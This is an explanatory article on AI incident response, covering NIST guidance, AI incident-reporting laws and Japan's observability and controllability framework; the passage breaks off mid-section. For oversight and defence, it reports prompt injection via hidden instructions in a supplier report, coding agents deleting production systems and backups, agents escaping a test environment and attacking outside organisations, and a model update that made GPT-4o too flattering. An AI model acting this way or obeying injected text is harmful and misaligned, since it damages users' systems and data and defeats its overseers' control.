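# Incident response for AI systems: detecting, containing and recovering from failures

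## What is incident response for AI, and how does it differ from reporting?

Incident response means preparing for incidents, detecting and analysing them, containing them, and recovering from them. The practice comes from computer security, and organisations now apply it to AI systems too. These systems can be attacked like any other software, but they can also do harm without an attacker, by giving false answers or taking damaging actions. Incident reporting is a separate activity that involves formally notifying an authority that a qualifying incident has happened.

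An invented case shows how incident response differs from reporting. An online shop charges for returns, but one Monday its support chatbot starts promising that they are free. Nothing crashes and no alarm goes off. On Tuesday afternoon, a refunds clerk notices that eleven customers that day have pasted in the same promise, and calls the engineer on duty. The engineer finds the promise in about four hundred recent conversations and sends questions about returns to human staff, leaving the chatbot to answer questions about delivery and sizes. The engineer then looks for the cause. A colleague had added last year's Christmas promotion to the folder of company documents the chatbot answers from. The engineer removes the file, tests the chatbot with several hundred wordings of the returns question, and lets it handle returns again. Meanwhile, the shop's lawyer works out whether to tell the four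 hundred customers, the chatbot's supplier and a regulator, though a mistake about free returns probably doesn't need to go to a regulator.

Noticing a fault, stopping it, repairing it and notifying others about it require different people, and a shop can be good at one and bad at the rest. If this shop had had an excellent lawyer but no record of conversations, it could have promptly sent a well-worded notice about a fault it could not measure or stop.

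### The life cycle inherited from computer security

The usual reference for this work is Special Publication 800-61 from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces it back to a NIST publication of 1991. Revision 2, of August 2012, set out four phases that many responders still know by heart:

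- **Preparation** covers everything an organisation does before anything goes wrong. In the shop, that means keeping the conversation records and deciding who may switch the chatbot off.
- **Detection and analysis** means noticing that something is wrong, confirming it, and finding out how far it reaches. The clerk and the engineer's search did this.
- **Containment, eradication and recovery** means limiting the harm, removing the cause and restoring the service.
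- **Post-incident activity** means working out what to change. The shop might decide that every promotion in the folder needs an expiry date.

Revision 2 drew these as a cycle, with the lessons of one incident feeding into preparation for the next. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, April 2025), which is revision 3, replaced this cycle. Nelson and colleagues write that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and recovery usually took a day or two, so a separate team could handle each one and draw the lessons at the end. They write that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so lessons drawn only at the end come too late.

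NIST therefore reorganised the guidance around the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing computer security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Lessons from all six functions feed continuously into an "Improvement" category within Identify. The content of the old phases is almost unchanged under the new headings.

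A less conspicuous change probably matters more for AI. Nelson and colleagues stopped describing how to carry out each step, because the details change too often and vary too much between technologies to fit in one static document. Revision 3 instead lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve, so a team that needs to know how to take a model out of service has to find instructions elsewhere.

The four phases are still in use even though revision 3 replaced them, and it lets organisations use whichever life cycle suits them. The workflow in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework, follows the four phases. So does the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), though the institute (J-AISI) credits them to revision 3, where they appear only as the previous model.

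### Sharing, reporting and responding

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between incident response, incident reporting and information sharing, terms that people often use interchangeably. The Forum is a non-profit whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
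|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Between many parties | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Shared learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing and repairing |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

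Information sharing depends on trust and is mostly voluntary. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. That January, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had released a playbook for companies and federal agencies to voluntarily share information about AI security incidents (CISA, 2025). Reporting is mostly a legal requirement, triggered when a specific event meets set criteria. The Forum wants a clear boundary between the two, because companies will share less if giving an early warning triggers a duty to report. The Forum would leave near misses and odd signals to the voluntary channels.

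Its members are the companies that would have to do the reporting, so its preference for narrow reporting duties should carry somewhat less weight, but the distinction doesn't depend on that preference. The chatbot case needed an extensive response, might have justified sharing some information because other shops may use the same software, and probably didn't need a report. Customers keep receiving the false promise until someone switches the chatbot off, whatever deadline a law sets for a report.

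One weakness of the Forum's definition is that it starts the response only after someone has identified the incident, which leaves out the clerk. NIST counts detection as part of the response, and this wider definition is better for AI because a failing AI system often looks like a working one.

### What changes when the failing system is an AI

In ordinary software, a responder can usually reproduce a failure. The same input gives the same bad output, an engineer traces it to a defect in the code, and running the input again shows whether the patch worked. Microsoft argues in a post on its security blog that none of this holds for AI.

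A language model typically builds its answer through a series of weighted random choices, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. If the shop's chatbot makes its false promise in one answer out of twenty, an engineer who asks the question once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. One who asks it twenty times still has about a 36% chance of missing the fault. A complaint may therefore be true even if nobody can reproduce it, and one clean test after a repair is weak evidence that the fault is gone.

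The cause of an AI failure may also lie outside the code. Microsoft locates it in the interaction of training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's words and any documents the system fetched. An investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating one defect. Responders have to act well before the cause is understood. Brennen (2026) of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that reaching that understanding can take weeks.

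An AI system can also fail because of something outside the model. The shop's chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design in which a model answers from documents fetched at the time of the question. In the story, the model and the search both worked as intended, but the folder contained the wrong document. A bad document, a faulty external service and a model that made something up can all produce the same false sentence, and J-AISI points out that a team that records only questions and answers cannot tell which one caused it.

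An AI agent carries out tasks in several steps using tools and other software, so it can place an order or delete a file by mistake. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides that text in material the model reads, such as a web page or a supplier's report.

In a hypothetical case from J-AISI, a factory's planning agent reads an outside report containing hidden instructions and ships goods in the middle of the night. By the time staff notice, the shipment has gone. Company A (the developer) built the model, Company B (the provider) offered a service based on it, and Company C (the deployer) used that service in its factory. Company A says the model is normal, Company B says the command was unexpected, and Company C has too few records to investigate further. Several firms may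 share a fault in ordinary software too, but here each company may be describing its own part truthfully, and the failure came from the way the parts combined.

AI incidents also differ from security incidents in how responders classify and rank them. Security teams classify incidents by confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning whether someone saw, altered or blocked something they should not have. A chatbot that gives out dangerous instructions may have done none of these. Microsoft warns that a team without categories for such harms will file them under "other" and lose track of them. Severity also depends heavily on context, since the same technical fault can cause a wrong answer about medicine or in a trivia game. Speed makes these problems worse, because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

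Despite these differences, practitioners are adapting existing incident response methods rather than starting again. Microsoft keeps the old rules that one person must be in command and that containment must not wait for the investigation. Two speakers at a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 argued similarly, according to the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026). Robert Saul, who runs customer incident response at Amazon Web Services (AWS), described AI incident response as the same planning cycle with new assets, participants and ways to fail. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, an AI security company, agreed that the life cycle still applies, but argued that agents create a specific weakness in every phase. Containment, for instance, has to limit what an agent has authority to do, where responders used to cut off a segment of a network. James Perry of the security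 company CrowdStrike put more emphasis on what has changed, saying that existing methods did not anticipate AI infrastructure that is short-lived and often keeps no logs.

These are the judgments of experienced people, most of whom sell related services, rather than measurements of how responses turned out. Their views are closer than they may seem, because they all keep the phases and disagree only about how much of the content needs rewriting.

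### What counts as an AI incident

A team can only respond to what it recognises as an incident, and there is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes a July 2025 guide from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, which said that no definition had wide acceptance and no authoritative government body had issued one. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalls that the founders of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, chose the word "incident" in 2018 because "accident" leaves out intended harm and a "vulnerability" is not an event.

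NIST now works with two categories, which Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented at the May workshop in *AI Incident Management*. The first is **AI under attack**, where the AI system is the target. Its working definition, which comes from CISA's playbook, covers any event that "without lawful authority" damages, or is about to damage, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, of other systems it enables or creates, or of information stored on any of them. Examples include prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data. The second is **misuse or malfunction**, where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm without any compromise of its security. Examples include a criminal getting a model's help with a weapon, a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, and made-up answers.

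The categories are hard to apply during an incident because they sort incidents by cause, which responders learn last. On Tuesday afternoon the engineer could not know whether a colleague had misfiled the Christmas promotion, which would be a malfunction, or a prankster had planted it, which would be an attack. She had to do the same thing either way. Misuse blurs the line further. In McGregor's view, when a hosted model fulfils a request it should have refused, that is a security incident because someone has got past a guardrail. Nelson adds cases that fall outside the first category, such as an attacker who uses AI to write better phishing emails against a victim who has no AI.

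In-Q-Tel uses one broad category where NIST uses two. Brennen defines an AI incident as any event in which an AI system behaves in an undesirable or unexpected way and directly or indirectly harms people or property, or could have, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition includes near misses, which suits a response team, since it would rather hear about a problem too early, but would suit a reporting law much less well. Treating attacks and accidents together also makes practical sense. In a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021, In-Q-Tel and a partner found that 95% involved no attacker, so a plan that starts only when someone finds an intruder would have missed nearly all of them. The share without an attacker could well be lower now, because the sample predates ChatGPT and today's agents, and victims of attacks may keep quiet about them.

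J-AISI defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's behaviour departs from ethical norms or safety standards in unexpected ways, beyond the risk tolerance of society or of an organisation. This includes harms that no security category covers. It also means that two companies with different risk tolerances can classify the same event differently, and it is unclear whether a failure that everyone expected would count. The institute usefully adds that responders often treat an AI incident as an ordinary security incident at first, and discover the AI's role only when they analyse the cause.

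### The agent that had permission

These definitions are hardest to apply when an agent does damage while using only the permissions it was given. Something close to this happened at AWS in December 2025, although the parties dispute what it was. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays the Financial Times's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. In that account, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours. The Decoder adds that Amazon's AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and that AWS did not require anyone to review their changes until after the incident.

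Amazon rejects this reading. It calls the event a brief interruption to one service, a tool for viewing costs, in one of 39 regions. It blames user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role and that this could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

Even the Financial Times's version is hard to call an incident under the security definition. That definition is set out in a US law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), and SP 800-61 uses the same wording. Its first half, like NIST's working definition for AI under attack, covers only what happens "without lawful authority". The outage did affect availability, but the engineers had authority over the system and had passed that authority to the agent.

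Anthropic and Microsoft raised this problem in March 2026, when NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), which summarises the more than 80 substantive replies, reports that both companies want updated definitions because FISMA and SP 800-61 do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The Foundation for American Innovation's reply, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, describes the same gap as a detection problem, because an agent's behaviour can diverge from its authorised purpose even when its credentials are valid and someone legitimately granted its permissions.

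The existing wording could be defended in two ways. First, the second half of FISMA's definition also counts violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies, so it would cover an agent that breaks a written rule against deleting live systems. This helps only where someone has written the rule, and NIST's working definition for AI leaves the second half out. Second, permission to make changes may not include authority to make every change, just as a decorator with a key to the house has no authority to knock down a wall. That reading seems reasonable, and a court might accept it. But it does little for responders, because their security tools check for stolen passwords and strange logins, while the agent would be using a valid account to do something its role allows.

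The AWS case fits the other definitions more easily. It meets In-Q-Tel's because deleting a live environment is undesirable behaviour with at least potential harm to property. Whether it meets J-AISI's depends on how much disruption AWS was prepared to tolerate. NIST's second category includes harm from the *use* of an AI system, so user error would not by itself exclude the event, though it is debatable whether there was harm, since there were no customer complaints.

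In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, and customers lost reservations and records. The OECD's AI-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), classes this as an AI incident because harm actually occurred, without addressing the question of authority. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise defines incidents by their effects.

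A test based on harm determines what to call the event, but it doesn't give PocketOS a procedure to follow. Raunak and Cihon announced two NIST projects: an update of the security guidance for attacks on AI, and new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a particular focus on national security and public safety. A rental company's lost bookings would fall under the new recommendations, but far from their main focus. As of May 2026, those recommendations were still only planned.

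## Why does a duty to report not create the ability to respond?

A company in PocketOS's position would find more law about notifying an authority than guidance on repairing the damage. By December 2026 the EU, California, New York and China had adopted rules on reporting AI incidents. Most of these rules specify which incidents must be reported, how soon and to whom, and a company can comply with all of them while the harm continues.

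### What the laws require

Two of the main rules are Article 73 of the EU AI Act and a commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The others are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Article 14 of China's interim measures on generative AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Action against the harm |
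|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Investigation and corrective action after the report |
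| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories, which develop the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | 2 to 15 days, by severity | The report must describe corrective action |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers must publish how they would respond |
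| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | 72 hours | Similar to California's |
| China, Article 14 | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Unlawful content, or unlawful use by a customer | "Promptly", with no number of days | Stop and remove the content, correct the model, restrict the customer |

Article 73 has the most detailed procedure, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces in full. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The 15-, 10- and 2-day deadlines are outer limits. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This need not delay containment, since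 the provider doesn't have to wait for permission. But a team that replaces a faulty prompt would be wise to keep a copy of the old one.

Article 73 probably binds almost nobody yet. It began to apply with most of the Act on 2 August 2026, a date that an amending law called the AI Omnibus did not change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

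The Omnibus doesn't state that incident reporting must wait until then, but it is hard to see how a provider could owe a report about a category of system before the rules for it apply. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed duties when the EU institutions reached their provisional deal. Many systems may stay outside the rules for longer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), listed systems already on the market before December 2027 come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

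Under a separate duty in Article 55 of the Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of AI companies, signatories must also send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, send a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the records for at least five years.

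Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counts only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they would identify and respond to such incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's model with a shorter reporting deadline, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027.

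China's Article 14, in force since August 2023, differs by pairing the duty to report with a duty to repair. A provider that finds unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report to the authorities. But these duties apply only to unlawful content, which includes political speech that China forbids and excludes many ordinary failures. They would probably not cover the shop chatbot's promise of free returns or an agent that deletes its owner's database.

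Older laws may cover the same events. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Deloitte consultants, points out that an AI incident can trigger NIS2, the EU's security law for essential services, or DORA, its counterpart for finance. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. If a chatbot leaks personal data, the EU's data protection law gives the organisation responsible 72 hours to notify the regulator.

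### The argument that reporting is not enough

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned against assuming that a reporting mandate can substitute for the capacity to respond. The Forum's members bear these reporting duties, so its argument and the related objections are worth checking against the laws' texts.

A company can only report an incident that someone has detected. In all five sets of rules, the duty begins when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so a company doesn't miss a deadline if nobody notices. Article 73 narrows this loophole slightly, because the provider's 15 days can also start when the deployer finds out. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a company discovering that attackers have been using prompt injection successfully against its AI assistant for three weeks. When an attacker gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data, network monitoring records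 an ordinary successful request. Unless the company has logged prompts, outputs, tool calls and document searches, it cannot establish when the attack began or how far it spread, and its report will contain almost no useful information even if it is filed on time.

The EU code deals with part of this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users and downstream developers a clear way to report them. These measures help a company learn of harm that somebody else has noticed, but they would not reveal an undetected attack. Senior Commission officials seem to have seen the same gap after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) relays their view that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

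Reports also tend to arrive after the harm. Article 73 applies only once an incident has led to death, damage or another listed harm. No reporting deadline could have helped PocketOS, which lost its data in seconds. California's 24-hour rule is an exception because it covers an imminent risk, so a warning could reach the police before anyone gets hurt. Many AI incidents go on for days or weeks, like the three-week prompt injection. In those cases, a report could still protect later victims if someone who receives it can act.

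The authority that receives a report often can't do much about the incident. Article 73 gives the national authority seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. If a provider uses its full 15 days to report, the authority's deadline falls 22 days after the provider (or the deployer) became aware of the incident. For critical infrastructure, the deadline can fall 9 days after. The authority can order a company to withdraw a system, but it cannot itself revoke an agent's permissions or restore a database. SB 53 doesn't give California's emergency office the power to order a model offline.

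Some recipients of reports in the EU were also not ready. The Omnibus cites member states' delays in setting up governance frameworks as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Forum recommends building response capacity in parallel with reporting duties, and campaigners for strict enforcement take a similar position. The AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

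A weaker objection is that early deadlines fall before anyone knows the cause of the incident. The Forum says deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis will produce premature and unreliable reports. That is a fair warning for future laws, but these laws mostly avoid the mistake. Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, and lets the provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The EU code spreads its reports over the investigation. California requires the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on whether it arose from internal use of the model, which an engineer could write in an hour. Early reports still take attention, though, and in a small firm the person who writes the notice may be the one who should be switching off the agent.

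Finally, reporting thresholds leave out near misses. If an agent tries to delete a live database and a colleague stops it, Article 73 requires no report, although the colleague has learned what a responder needs to know. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, a post for a training firm, gives the real example of a "wiki" made by OpenAI's agents, which fell below the Act's threshold. This gap is partly deliberate, because too many minor reports could make the serious ones easy to miss. The voluntary sharing that the Forum prefers for near misses may well work better, but it lets the companies decide which warnings others see.

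The argument therefore holds for detection, for what recipients can do and for near misses. It holds partly for timing and mostly fails for early deadlines. It also applies to laws that require more than a report. Article 14 requires Chinese providers to stop the harm and remove content promptly, but that requirement doesn't give a company the means to find the content or to correct the model without breaking something else.

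The Future of Life Institute's comparison offers thin evidence on this. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all operate under Article 14. Z.ai told the institute that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year. It also described a response plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. The institute lists nothing similar for DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, which may lack these measures or may not have answered.

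The institute found no published OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents, yet the company said it could rapidly roll back models worldwide and had done so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. These are the companies' own accounts, but they suggest that a firm can be able to respond without a published reporting procedure, and that firms under the same law can differ widely in what they are prepared to do.

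### What reporting can do

Defenders of a duty to report can reply that it pushes companies to build the abilities they lack. Under the EU code, a report must include a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and a root-cause analysis. A company can only supply these if it was keeping records before the incident, so the duty indirectly requires logging. Meghnagi and colleagues tell security teams that having no AI response plan now has regulatory consequences, and their 90-day programme starts with checking logs and working out which notification rules apply to each system. Deloitte sells this kind of advice, but companies do tend to fund work that a regulator may ask about.

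A duty to report can also give companies a reason to look less carefully, because they will have less to report if the deadline runs from when they become aware of an incident. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the law also punishes a failure to look. In Europe, Pinsent Masons lists monitoring and record-keeping, along with incident reporting, among the high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed. Until December 2027, most providers of systems that the Act treats as high-risk will therefore have neither the reporting duty nor the duties that would help them comply with it.

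A second benefit is that an authority can see patterns that no single company can. Suppose thirty shops use the same chatbot software, and each finds one odd promise about refunds. Each shop would reasonably blame its own documents, but someone who received all thirty reports would suspect the supplier. California's law provides for this by requiring the state's emergency office to publish anonymised summaries of critical safety incidents each year from 2027, although it defines those incidents so narrowly that there may be little to summarise.

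Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, makes the fullest case for going further. Turri works at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US government funds, and the views are the author's own. Turri argues that AI failures are hard to understand from outside because they depend on the place of use, on changes such as data updates and retraining, and on models whose inner workings nobody can fully explain. Public databases assembled from news stories will therefore miss much of what matters. Turri proposes three things:

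- a mandatory repository under federal oversight, so that reports come first-hand and someone can validate and investigate them
- a channel that removes names, so that engineers and whistleblowers can describe failures in detail without fear of reprisals
- a register of AI systems, compiled before anything goes wrong, which investigators could link to incident reports to trace a system's history

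Turri's models are aviation, where reports cover a flight from loading to disembarkation, and computer security, where every publicly known vulnerability has its own identifier. Both fields suggest that the scheme could work, but the first two proposals conflict somewhat, because an investigator can't easily validate a report once the name of the person who filed it has been removed. US aviation handles this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential reports and remove the names only after its analysts have had a chance to call the people who filed them. An AI version would need a similarly trusted intermediary, and containment would still fall to whoever runs the system.

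The third benefit is that outsiders can check the company's own account. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave documents to the AI Office voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Uuk reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its security and risk assessment since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A company busy containing an incident has little reason to volunteer such answers, and a regulator would have trouble insisting on them if the company had no legal duty to provide them.

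### Incidents before a model is released

Those requests have also exposed a gap in the law. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the cases had raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

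The doubt comes from Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development of a model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The plain wording supports lawyers who rely on this exclusion. The exclusion is also sensible, since most failed experiments stay in the laboratory and regulators do not need to hear about them.

One argument that the Act still applies is that the exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach live systems belonging to other people. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an escape well. Another argument is that the exclusion ends once a model is on the market, so it would not cover tests of a model that customers can already use. This could settle some cases, but it leaves out unreleased models, which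 a company may know least about.

The remaining argument relies on Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission may favour this argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the strongest of the three arguments, because a duty to assess risks from development would mean little if it began only at release. The exclusion is still an obstacle, and no court has settled the question.

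Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether even the best-documented incident had to be reported. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. A company under less public scrutiny, whose lawyer shared that doubt, might not have reported the incident.

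If the exclusion does apply, the organisation that the agents broke into might have to notify its own regulators under NIS2 or data protection law, while the developer, the only party able to stop the agents, would not have to report the incident under the AI Act. California avoids this gap, since its reports must state whether an incident arose from internal use. But its definition of a reportable incident would exclude most break-ins in which nobody was hurt, so a similar event could still go unreported there.

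As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal investigations. Stanciuc reports that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or be delayed until January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Even if proceedings began in December, that would be about five months after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

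## What does the Japan AI Safety Institute's guidance describe?

The reporting laws contain little about what a company should be able to do between noticing a failure and ending it. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) addresses this in its Approach Book for AI Incident Response, published on 9 January 2026. The book proposes an "AI Incident Response System" (AI-IRS), which is a framework rather than software that a company can install. It consists of two questions about any AI system (how much of it can responders see, and how much can they stop?) and a sketch of the mechanisms that would let them see and stop more.

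### Status, readers and premise

The Japanese government set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024 to support ministries and companies. It writes guides and builds evaluation tools but is not a regulator, so companies do not have to follow the Approach Book. According to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, compared with about 200 at the UK AI Security Institute.

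J-AISI calls AI-IRS a conceptual framework. It also published a short slide version, *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response (Summary Edition)* (2026), which says it is not a list of best practices. The aim is to raise awareness and give organisations a starting point for their own work.

J-AISI wrote the guidance for executives responsible for AI or security, teams that handle security incidents, and policymakers. It is also meant for smaller firms, where one administrator may manage both security and AI. An appendix contains five yes-or-no questions for executives, such as whether they see the need to monitor and control AI, and lists the relevant chapter to read for each "no". Executives could follow most of the guidance, but it has few instructions for security engineers.

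The premise of the *AI Incident Response Approach Book* is that AI incidents are inevitable. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) argues that an AI system depends on models, data and outside services that affect one another, and that its behaviour can change once people start using it. Testing before release will therefore miss some risks, and an organisation should prepare to limit damage as well as try to prevent it. Even if incidents were only possible, the risk of serious harm would be reason enough to prepare. The Japanese text of J-AISI's *Release of the AI Incident Response Approach Book* (2026) describes incidents only as something that can happen.

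J-AISI wants organisations to have what it calls an AI incident response "posture", meaning that they can assess an anomaly, decide what to do, act on the decision, and explain their reasons afterwards. An organisation chart and a written plan don't count as a posture unless the functions they describe work in practice.

### Observability and controllability

J-AISI judges readiness by two criteria. **Observability** is how well responders can follow in real time the system's state, the basis for its decisions and the flow of data through it, and it corresponds to detection and analysis in the traditional life cycle. **Controllability** is how well they can halt, change or limit the system's behaviour, and it corresponds to containment, eradication and recovery. J-AISI sets no separate criterion for preparation or post-incident work because it concentrates on the emergency itself.

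The two criteria give four quadrants:

| | Responders can control the system | Responders cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Responders can observe it** | Ideal: they find the faulty part and stop only that part | Limited control: they can see the problem but cannot intervene |
| **Responders cannot observe it** | Limited observation: they can stop the system but cannot find the cause, so they stop too much | Unmanaged: they can do neither, which is the most dangerous state |

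The shop whose chatbot promised free returns was close to the ideal, since its engineer could search past conversations and stop the chatbot from answering returns questions while it kept handling others. Without the conversation records, the shop would have had limited observation, and she would have had to switch the whole chatbot off. The shop would have had limited control if she had the records but only the supplier could change the chatbot, and the supplier's support desk was closed until morning. With no records and no way to switch the chatbot off, the shop could only have waited for more customers to complain.

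Precise control depends on observation, though the table makes the two abilities look independent. An engineer can switch off a whole chatbot without knowing what is wrong with it, but she can't remove one bad document until she knows which document it is. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a set of slides that J-AISI's chief researcher prepared for the NIST workshop in May, recommends improving both abilities in a balanced way. A company that has neither should probably start with the off switch, because it works even when the first warning comes from a customer and nobody understands the fault.

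The parts of one system can also fall into different quadrants. A shop may be able to inspect and change its own documents but not see inside the model, which runs on another company's servers. The quadrants are therefore more useful for judging each component than the whole system.

Nimura calls the two criteria measurable, but J-AISI gives no units or thresholds for them. A team could choose its own measures, such as the share of answers whose source documents it can name, or how many minutes it needs to disconnect one tool. Without figures like these, two auditors could easily put the same company in different quadrants.

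### The gaps in RAG systems and agents

J-AISI compares its two criteria with existing practice, using NIST's SP 800-61 as the reference. In ordinary software, engineers know the components in advance, so they can decide at the design stage what to log and what counts as abnormal. When something goes wrong, they isolate a familiar unit such as a server, an account or part of a network. An AI system may use different documents, tools and outside services for each request, so logs designed around fixed components can miss relevant information, and it is hard to know which unit to isolate.

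This comparison is slightly unfair to NIST, because Nelson and colleagues left step-by-step instructions out of revision 3 for every technology, not just AI. But responders still need instructions for AI that revision 3 doesn't provide, and J-AISI's analysis of RAG systems and agents is the most useful part of the book.

**RAG systems.** J-AISI wants the team that runs a RAG system to record the searches, the documents they returned and the connections to outside databases. The summary edition adds the prompt and context behind each answer. With these records, a responder who finds a false answer can work backwards:

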